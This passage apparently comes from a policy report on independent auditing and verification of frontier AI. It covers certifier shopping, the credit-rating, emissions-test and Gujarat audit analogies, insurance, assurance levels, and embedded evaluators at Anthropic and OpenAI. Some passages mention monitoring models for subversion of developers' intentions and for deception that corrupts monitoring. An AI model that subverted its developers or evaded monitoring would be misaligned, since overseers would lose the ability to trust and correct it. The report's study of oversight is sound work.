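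Some states are starting smaller. Connecticut's SB 5 provides for a pilot with up to five IVOs. With so few, officials could compare their methods closely and perhaps have two of them assess the same system. A pilot this small can show whether the IVOs get adequate access, how much they charge and whether companies act on their findings, but not whether verification prevents rare disasters. According to PRIA's summary, Virginia's HB 797 orders only a study, which was due on November 1, 2026, of whether an IVO framework is feasible.

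The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first. Trahan or another member would then have to introduce a new bill, which would start again in committee. Trahan's rewrite may keep the licensing scheme, but she could change any part of it. The bill would stop states from adding their own requirements in the same areas, so its return would affect how much of California's November report the state could carry out.

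### Self-assessment, notified bodies and appointed experts in the EU

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems with a particular use and for general-purpose models. It calls systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and credit high-risk. The main check on these systems is a conformity assessment, a procedure to show that a system meets the law's requirements before it goes on sale. In most of these areas the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, does the assessment itself. EU legislators have postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

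Some systems need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out conformity assessments. If a product already requires outside inspection, as many medical devices do, the inspection also covers its AI. Certain biometric systems also need a notified body if the provider has not fully applied the relevant European standards. If the police or immigration authorities are going to use such a system, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

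The provider pays the notified body, much as an American developer would pay an IVO. But where the law requires the body's certificate, the provider cannot sell the system without it. Neither California nor the FRONTIER Act gives a private verifier the power to block a sale this way. The EU can delegate this decision more safely for a medical device than for a frontier model, because device inspectors have detailed standards to apply and decades of experience. The EU Act lets notified bodies subcontract if the provider consents, and makes them fully responsible for the subcontractor's work. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule on responsibility but does not give the developer a veto over subcontractors.

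Notified bodies have no such role for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and the federal bill. The developer must evaluate such a model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks it finds. The Act lets the developer do this work itself, but the code of practice asks companies that sign it to use external evaluators in many cases.

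The European Commission enforces these rules through the AI Office. It can also evaluate a model if the developer's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. It may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and may demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

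The Commission contracts out the technical work here without delegating its decisions, since it chooses the experts and decides what to do about their findings. It can also change the scope of the work if the experts discover something unexpected, whereas METR and Redwood Research had to accept the week that OpenAI had picked. The drawback is limited coverage, because the Commission has to consult a board of national representatives first and the power is meant for particular doubts about particular models. Unless the Commission uses the power often, developers will still arrange most evaluations of the most capable models in Europe.

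## Certifiers chosen and paid by the companies they certify

A developer that arranges its own evaluation chooses the evaluator and usually pays for the work. The American laws and bills on independent verification also let the developer choose. A certifier, meaning any private body whose approval is useful to a developer, therefore depends for its income on the companies it judges. Competition between certifiers can lower standards, because developers can try one certifier after another until one approves, and certifiers can become more lenient so that developers come to them first.

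### How shopping weakens a certificate

Shopping for a certifier works even when every certifier is honest, because honest certifiers make mistakes. Suppose that each one independently rejects a dangerous system with probability 0.9 and that the developer needs only one pass. If the developer tries n certifiers, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9^n.

| Certifiers the developer can ask | Chance that a dangerous system gets a pass |
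|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 7 | 52% |

Anyone who relies on a certificate now learns less from it, even though no certifier has lowered its standards. If 10 of 100 systems are dangerous and certifiers always pass the other 90, then about 1 in 91 certified systems is dangerous with one certifier, and about 4 in 94 with five.

The example makes several assumptions:

- The certifiers' mistakes are independent. If they all ran the same test and it missed the same danger, asking five of them would help the developer no more than asking one. Real certifiers probably share some blind spots, which would put the figure for five somewhere between 10% and 41%.
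- All certifiers are equally strict. If one of the five rejected only half of the dangerous systems, the chance of a pass would rise to 67%. A developer that knew which one to ask would have an even chance at the first attempt.
- The developer submits the same system each time. If it fixed the problem after a refusal, a later pass would be good news.
- Another attempt costs little, and nobody hears about the refusals. A certifier that knew why its predecessor had said no would look harder in the same place.

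Developers can also have a good reason to try another certifier after a refusal. If each certifier independently rejects one safe system in ten by mistake, a single certifier keeps a tenth of safe systems off the market, while five would all reject the same safe system only once in 100,000 cases. A ban on second opinions would therefore keep more safe systems off the market. Publishing every refusal would do less harm, because developers could still try other certifiers, and a customer could see that a system had one pass and four refusals and ask why.

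### The credit-ratings model

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a bond or a similar investment is to default, and the issuer that is selling the investment pays them. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, a working paper whose final version appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012, model this market as follows:

1. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability p.
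2. The agency sets a fee, φ, and examines the investment. Its conclusion is right with probability e, which is more than one half.
3. The agency proposes a rating, which may differ from its real conclusion.
4. The issuer sees the proposal and pays only if it wants the rating published.
5. Investors decide how much to buy. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives. Trusting investors take a rating at face value and read nothing into a missing one.
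6. If the investment defaults, investors find out whether the agency lied. If it did, they ignore its ratings from then on, and it loses future profits worth ρ.

An issuer never pays for a bad rating, so an agency that has found a bad investment earns nothing by telling the truth. If it lies, it earns φ but puts ρ at risk. The investment really is bad with probability e and would then default with probability p, so the agency's expected loss is e × p × ρ. It lies when

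φ > e p ρ

In one example, an agency charges a $1 million fee, is right 90% of the time, and has future profits worth $10 million at stake. If bad investments default 20% of the time, a lie costs the agency $1.8 million on average, more than the fee, so it tells the truth. If they default only 10% of the time, a lie costs $0.9 million, so the agency lies. The model predicts more inflated ratings in boom years, when agencies are less likely to be found out and more investors are trusting.

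Reputation therefore restrains a certifier only if poor work comes to light, people can tell a lie from an honest mistake, and the certifier's future business is worth much more than the fee. A large client weakens this restraint. Bolton and colleagues show that a rating agency is more inclined to inflate the ratings of an issuer that brings it repeated or bigger deals, and a frontier developer would be that kind of client for almost any certifier.

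The incentive to be honest is much weaker still when catastrophes are rare. If a dangerous AI model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agency in the example would need future profits worth about $1.1 billion for honesty to pay better than a $1 million fee. An evaluation firm is unlikely to be worth that much.

A second agency both weakens and strengthens the temptation to lie. Each agency can charge less for an inflated rating, because a second good rating is worth less to the issuer than the first, but each also has less future profit to lose. The effect on ratings shopping is clearer, because when two honest agencies disagree, the issuer publishes only the good rating and trusting investors never learn about the bad one. Bolton and colleagues find that two truthful agencies leave society worse off than one, even though the two together know more. Two are better only if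 they would tell the truth where a monopolist would lie, and this exception disappears in a two-period version of the model, where an agency that loses its reputation loses its later fees. The paper cites evidence from Becker and Milbourn that corporate bond ratings deteriorated as a third agency, Fitch, became a more serious competitor.

These results hold only if enough investors trust the ratings, but the law can make investors act as if they do. A fund manager whose rules allow only highly rated bonds wants a high rating even if he doubts it. Similarly, a certificate that protects a developer in court benefits the developer whether or not anybody believes it. The more legal weight a legislature gives to certificates, the more a lenient certifier can charge for one.

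### Emissions tests and breast implants

Car inspections show the pressure on certifiers to please the customers who choose and pay them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle-emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State, where drivers must have the test but can choose the garage. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. The study is observational, so places with many garages may differ from other places in ways that also affect the pass rate, but the risk of losing customers is a plausible cause.

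New York restricted the price of a test, so garages could not compete by charging less, and leniency was one of the few other ways to attract drivers. New garages in particular used it to win customers. If a government fixed the fees of AI certifiers but let developers choose among them, the certifiers might also compete by being lenient.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. EU law required PIP to have an outside certifier, called a notified body, and it hired the German company TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system and design file. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it did not test the implants or check the purchase records, which would have shown what silicone PIP was buying. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming, and its staff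 hid the evidence. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures.

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to be vigilant if they had evidence of a problem. The case shows that a certifier can follow the accepted procedure and still miss a crude fraud when the procedure consists of reading the client's documents. An AI certifier would have a similar weakness if it read a developer's safety file without confirming that the file described the model in use. The case does not show that TÜV went easy on PIP to keep its business, and TÜV maintained that PIP had deceived it.

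### The Gujarat trial

Researchers have tested whether better incentives can make private auditors honest, though with auditors of factories rather than AI. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial that the researchers ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

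Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting plants had needed a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper: audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate from the regulator every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and risked losing their certification over an inaccurate report. An audit firm could not keep the same client for more than three years in a row. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800 to carry out, but plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, and many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

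The trial covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed the rules:

- Assignment: the researchers allocated auditors to plants at random, and a plant had to use the one it got.
- Pay: auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
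- Re-inspection: engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited plants of this kind themselves.
- Bonus: in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the least accurate quarter $700. The re-inspections determined accuracy.

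The other 240 plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the researchers had engineers repeat some measurements there too, so they could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and the re-inspection, in standard deviations | 0.30 too low | about 0.09 too low |
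| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-inspection readings for airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the re-inspections found that 59% did. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the cluster of readings just below the limit shows that some auditors were still inventing numbers.

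Better auditors choosing to join the scheme cannot explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules than at the others.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by how the regulator punished violations, which gave the worst polluters the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess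 was under half the limit. The average fall is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. The researchers tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300. They warn that two years may be too short to reveal some problems, such as collusion between auditors and re-inspectors. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year under either system, so the reform did not reduce non-filing.

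Gujarat adopted the main ideas. The regulator approved changes to the scheme in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that helped fund the trial. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the guidelines issued that year require random assignment.

### How far the Gujarat results apply to AI

The most useful result for AI policy is that the same audit firms behaved differently when their incentives changed. Gujarat already required auditors to be qualified, limited their repeat business and threatened them with decertification. Legislators are now writing similar independence rules for AI auditors, but in Gujarat these rules were not enough while plants chose and paid their auditors.

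More accurate reports led plants to pollute less because the reports went to a regulator that could cut off their electricity. When an AI auditor reports only to the developer, as California's AB 1405 allows, its reports don't go to a regulator with that kind of power.

The measurements are harder to apply to AI. Two engineers who sample the same pipe ten days apart with the same equipment should get similar numbers, so a large difference suggests cheating or carelessness. Two expert teams may honestly disagree about whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, and both may be wrong. A bonus for matching the re-inspector would then reward evaluators for saying what everyone else says and discourage them from reporting an unusual danger. Compliance audits are more like the pipe measurements, because a second auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised,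 kept the logs and sent a warning to the right person.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so a random draw could easily produce a new match. By contrast, only a handful of companies build frontier models, and an evaluator needs time to understand each one's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields such as finance, where an auditor has to learn a client's books, and these would make sense for AI too. They add that auditors may have more valuable reputations to protect when there are few of them, but the credit rating agencies show that this is not always enough.

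### Paying private regulators for vigilance

Gujarat's auditors earned their bonus for accuracy, whether or not they found a violation. Paying them only for finding violations might seem more efficient. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares the two approaches for private AI regulators of the kind Hadfield and Clark propose.

In the model, AI companies race to be first to market with a new capability. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but creates a risk of disaster. A private regulator can be careful, which costs 1 unit and detects unsafe work with probability 0.6, or careless, which costs nothing and detects nothing. The companies see how careful their regulator is before deciding how safely to work. Some always work safely, some never do, and others work safely only under a careful regulator. Over time, regulators and companies tend to copy their most successful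 peers.

The government can pay regulators in either of two ways:

- Bounty: it pays 1.2 units when a regulator catches an unsafe company, and nothing otherwise.
- Vigilant incentive: it pays every regulator 1.2 units, but takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company.

These payments give the regulator the following profits. The figures for the vigilant incentive with unsafe companies assume that there are two unsafe rivals and that the regulator keeps its money only if it catches both.

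| How the companies behave | Bounty: careful / careless regulator | Vigilant incentive: careful / careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 / 0 | −0.57 / 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |

The result depends on the bottom row, where companies watch the regulator and behave accordingly. Under a bounty, a careful regulator deters them, so it finds nothing and isn't paid. It then stops investing in detection, and the companies go back to cutting corners. Under the vigilant incentive, a careful regulator keeps its payment because the companies are safe, while a careless one must return it. The payment only needs to exceed the extra cost of being careful.

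The other rows show that the vigilant incentive also has weaknesses. If every company is safe whatever the regulator does, regulators earn more by being careless, so they may become complacent until unsafe work returns. If no company ever works safely, even careful regulators lose money and give up. Bova and colleagues see an advantage in this, because private regulators tend to drop out in cases where society would benefit from companies moving faster. In their comparison, a government regulator that is always careful does more to reduce unsafe work but also slows companies down in those cases. However, in the model, over-regulation matters much less when a disaster would do large harm to outsiders, so this argument against direct government regulation is much weaker for catastrophic risks.

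The conclusions depend on two strong assumptions: that companies can tell how careful a regulator is, and that the government can discover what the regulator missed. If the government finds out only after a catastrophe, it can take back a fee, but the deterrent has already failed. The paper therefore recommends that governments keep monitoring AI companies themselves. The model also matches companies with regulators instead of letting them look for a careless one. The vigilant incentive therefore addresses lazy certifiers, but a government would still need another way to stop companies from seeking them out.

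Bounties for reporting violations can arise unintentionally. If customers or officials judge certifiers by how many violations they report, a certifier whose clients have become safer will look worse and may be tempted to exaggerate minor problems.

### Comparing the remedies

Each of the main remedies addresses a different part of the problem. The table covers each one separately, assuming nothing else changes.

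| Remedy | Can the developer still look for a lenient certifier? | Does leniency still pay? | Does anyone check the certifier's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment by the state | No | Yes, if the developer can negotiate the fee or pay extra | No |
| Fees from a common pool | Yes | Yes, because lenient certifiers attract more clients | No |
| Random re-inspection | Yes | Less, because some lenient reports come to light | Yes |
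| Certifier liability | Yes | Less, if victims can win in court and collect | A court, after the harm |
| Mandatory insurance | It can look for a lenient insurer instead | Less, because the insurer pays for accidents | The insurer, for losses up to the policy limit |

Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures in their trial depended on one another. Without re-inspection, auditors would probably have kept the higher pay without improving their audits. Even with re-inspection, they would still have wanted a reputation for leniency if they had not been assigned to the companies they audited.

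#### Assignment by the state

If a public body assigns certifiers, a developer has one attempt and can't improve its odds of passing by trying several. Scholl objects that this destroys the competition that is supposed to make private verifiers innovate. A certifier that gets the same number of clients whatever it does has little reason to invent a better test. The state could preserve some competition, and direct it at accuracy, by giving more work to certifiers that do better in re-inspections. But it would need to measure accuracy, which it often can't do for rare dangers.

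Assigning certifiers to companies also gives the government more power. Officials could send a friendly certifier to a favoured company and a hostile one to a critic. A public lottery among qualified certifiers would make this harder, though a lottery among three offers little protection if officials decide who qualifies. Certifiers also specialise, so the lottery should not send a cybersecurity firm to assess biological risk.

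The political obstacles may be larger than the technical ones. In May 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain complex investments. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required a study of the idea, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up such a board.

#### Pooled fees and published refusals

A levy on developers could fund a fixed fee for certifiers, paid whatever they conclude. In the ratings model, paying the agency before it gives its verdict removes its reason to inflate ratings, and New York's attorney general reached an agreement along these lines with the three main agencies in 2008. Bolton and colleagues point out that paying in advance does not stop an issuer from hiding a bad rating and asking another agency. Also requiring every rating to be published would solve that in the model, although in practice issuers might sound out agencies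 informally before requesting a rating.

An agency that is paid in advance may also do as little work as possible, so the ratings paper recommends that a regulator oversee its methods as well. Doing the same for AI would require officials who can recognise a weak evaluation, and governments are short of them.

#### Random re-inspection

Re-inspection works best on certifiers with many clients. If an auditor files ten false reports and each has a 20% chance of being re-inspected, the chance that at least one is re-inspected is 89%. With two false reports, it is 36%. AI certifiers will have few clients, so a government might have to repeat half of all assessments, or every assessment of the most capable models, to deter false reports as effectively as Gujarat's programme did. That would be expensive, and developers would have to give a second team the same access.

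After PIP, the EU required notified bodies to make surprise visits to device manufacturers at least once every five years. On a surprise visit to an AI developer, a certifier might test the model that customers are using that day instead of a copy the developer has prepared. It might also pick an internal log at random and trace what happened to the warnings in it.

#### Certifier liability

Making careless certifiers compensate victims would make it more expensive for them to pass something that should fail. US rating agencies avoided such liability for years, partly by arguing that a rating is an opinion protected as free speech. PIP's victims had mixed success suing TÜV. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a patient's claim in 2017, but a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021, eleven years after the fraud came to light.

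Like a developer, a certifier can lose no more than it owns. If a dangerous model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a certifier worth $20 million can expect to lose at most $20,000 by passing it, much less than thorough testing costs. Full liability could also deter careful certifiers, which have the most to lose. Liability is more useful for common, moderate harms that courts can trace to a specific mistake.

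#### Mandatory insurance

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes making developers buy liability insurance. An insurer would back its assessment of a developer with its own capital. Part of the appeal is that insurers have more money than certifiers.

The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but a lenient insurer, unlike a lenient certifier, would have to pay for the accidents it failed to foresee. An insurer can also do more than pass or fail a developer. It can charge a careless developer more, exclude certain uses, or require better security before it renews a policy. Steam boilers are an encouraging precedent. American boiler insurers began inspecting their customers' boilers in the 1860s because preventing explosions cost them less than paying claims.

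### Whether insurers can price rare catastrophes

Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn from the claims. AI may also cause frequent moderate losses, such as stolen data, failed software or bad medical advice, which insurers could learn to price. Catastrophes are harder to price for three reasons, one of which is the lack of data.

If experts' estimates of a developer's yearly risk of a $100 billion catastrophe ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the expected loss would be between $10 million and $1 billion a year. An insurer could justify any premium in that range, so the premium would be a poor measure of the developer's safety. Competition might push premiums towards the bottom of the range, because an insurer that charged too little would probably make money for years. Insurers cover hurricanes, which are also rare and destructive, using long weather records and physical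 models of storms. Even so, several went bankrupt after Hurricane Andrew in 1992. Nobody has comparable records for AI, and each new model may change the risk.

The losses could also come all at once. Insurance works by pooling many risks that are unlikely to cause losses at the same time. If thousands of businesses rely on the same AI model, one flaw could produce claims from all of them in the same week.

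The most awkward problem is the policy limit. No insurer would promise to pay $100 billion for one customer. Suppose the policy pays up to $1 billion and a safety measure would cut the yearly risk of the catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The measure would save society $50 million a year on average but the insurer only $500,000. If it cost the developer $5 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it. A different measure that reduced the damage from $100 billion to $10 billion would save nothing for the insurer, which would pay the full $1 billion either way.

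Governments have had to step in for other risks of this kind. Under the American system for nuclear accidents, set up by the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a large reactor now needs about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the reactor operators contribute, and the law caps their liability at a total of roughly $16 billion. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, many insurers stopped offering terrorism coverage, and Congress agreed the next year to share the losses so that they would offer it again.

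A shared fund would give each AI developer a reason to worry about the others' safety. But with so few developers, the fund might be too small to cover a catastrophe, and the same accident could ruin several members. The government would then have to cover the largest losses. It could charge developers according to their risk, but officials would have to estimate that risk themselves.

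## Evaluation as a separate service

Insurers, officials who have to estimate a developer's risk, and customers who use its models for important work all depend on somebody testing those models. Evaluation consists of at least six jobs, and outsiders can do some of them much more easily than others.

| Part | Who could do it | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risks and thresholds | A legislature or agency with expert advice, though developers mostly do it now | A list of its models and their uses, including internal ones |
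| Designing the tests | Specialist firms, universities, government laboratories | Information on how people use the model and what safeguards surround it |
| Gaining access | Anyone, for a public product; otherwise only someone the developer or the law lets in | Accounts, documents, staff time |
| Running the tests | Any competent evaluator, even a rival developer | A fixed version of the model, computing power, proof that customers or staff use the same version |
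| Interpreting the results | Experts who know how the developer trained and tested the model | Logs, training details, explanations from staff |
| Publishing them | The evaluator or a public body | A promise not to block unfavourable findings |

Whoever chooses which risks to test limits what the rest of the evaluation can cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks into four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It found that developers' policies fully cover only theft and tampering, and that SB 53 leaves out the social harms. An evaluator that tests only what a policy mentions will have the same gaps.

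Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can send inputs and read outputs, much as a customer does. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal workings, and gray-box access gives a partial view of them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, which makes their work less rigorous. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

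Many organisations could run the tests, including rival developers. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models. Both had relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models at least as well aligned as its own, so rivals don't always judge each other harshly. But they have an obvious interest in the result, and they are unlikely to show each other their unreleased models.

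Interpreting benchmark results takes more inside knowledge than running the benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an estimate METR published in November 2026, using an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR thought this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers had tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. Running the same benchmarks again would not show which explanation was right.

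### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence the conclusions of an outside assessment deserve. They call these assessments audits, which include testing models as well as checking records and claims. An auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor, because the level measures only confidence in the conclusion.

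| Level | Length | Access and evidence | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with the option of switching off safety filters; some internal documents; a few interviews | Skills that only expert testers can bring out; differences between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
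| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; interviews across the company | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
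| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the chips; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ most in how far the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for instance by repeating some of the company's tests, but still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment. An AAL-4 audit is meant to work even if the company has large resources and takes every chance to cheat. This is closer to checking an arms control treaty than to ordinary auditing, and Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an AI agreement between the United States and China.

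One way to detect concealment is to account for the developer's computing power. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and its records show what 92,000 of them were doing over three months. The other 8,000 may have been idle, or the developer may have used them to train an undisclosed model. An auditor with only the developer's own records can't easily tell which, so the higher levels call for logs that nobody can alter unnoticed and, at AAL-4, for checks on the chips themselves.

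Higher levels are also meant to prevent what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part of a company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor might approve the public product while staff use a more dangerous research model internally. A company might relax a filter the day after the test. Two components might each be safe alone but dangerous together, which is Leveson's point about valves and plants. Or the public product might be well protected while the servers holding the model's weights are not, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards.

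As of December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access and delivered one-off assessments, while the best practice reached AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues count METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first assessments at that level. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, and METR obtained more unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation (METR, 2025). Both the report and the review changed as a result, which is good for accuracy but makes it harder for readers to see METR's original objections.

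The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It judged that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, the last two only if significant investment began soon. Several of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, so they have an interest in the market they describe. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. An audit priced at $5 million a year would take about 0.15% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion over three years, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a very large developer.

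Secrecy is a harder problem, because a developer fears that an auditor will leak its methods, and an auditor fears that a developer will train its model on the test questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that runs an evaluation inside a sealed part of a chip, where each side can keep its material hidden from the other. So far they have tried it only on small systems that customers do not use.

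### The September pledges and the White House Accord

An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training instead of receiving it shortly before release. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring such evaluators into the company with access comparable to an employee's. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would follow.

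The voluntary accord that the companies signed at the White House on September 29 is looser. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which reprints a CNBC report, quotes the accord's call to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Because of the "or", a company could hire an auditor who reads its records but never tests a model, or an evaluator who tests one model but never sees the records. Neither the pledges nor the accord specified who would pay the outsiders, what they could see or whom they would report to.

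The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists independence, including freedom from financial or operational dependence, among the things an evaluator needs. Accenture has many other clients, so Anthropic's fees may matter little to it, but the joint business gives it another reason to keep Anthropic content.

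On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers that Anthropic is also developing for evaluators. Evaluators in the most restricted tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may criticise in public. The highest tier adds employee-like access. The story also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open during the talks.

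OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Transluce is another non-profit evaluator, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside models. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that tough tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it.

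| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with office space, company equipment and internal systems; no customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, model architecture | Without approval, but Anthropic can redact narrow categories of information |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
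| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual restriction on publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. If Apollo can't establish a claim independently, it may publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it, though it may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This protects OpenAI from a researcher's mistaken remark, but it also gives the company a say over whether Apollo can publish the evidence that an embedded evaluator is best placed to collect.

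In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators get only some of the resources employees use. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention the pledge. It also called them a first phase, so access may grow.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

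An embedded evaluator needs company employees who will tell it where to look. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on it.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only orally and without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. In his post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* reproduces, he added that talking to METR was his job and that he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied having shared any of the company's intellectual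 property. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, and that she had once needed this access for her work and had been unable to get it removed.

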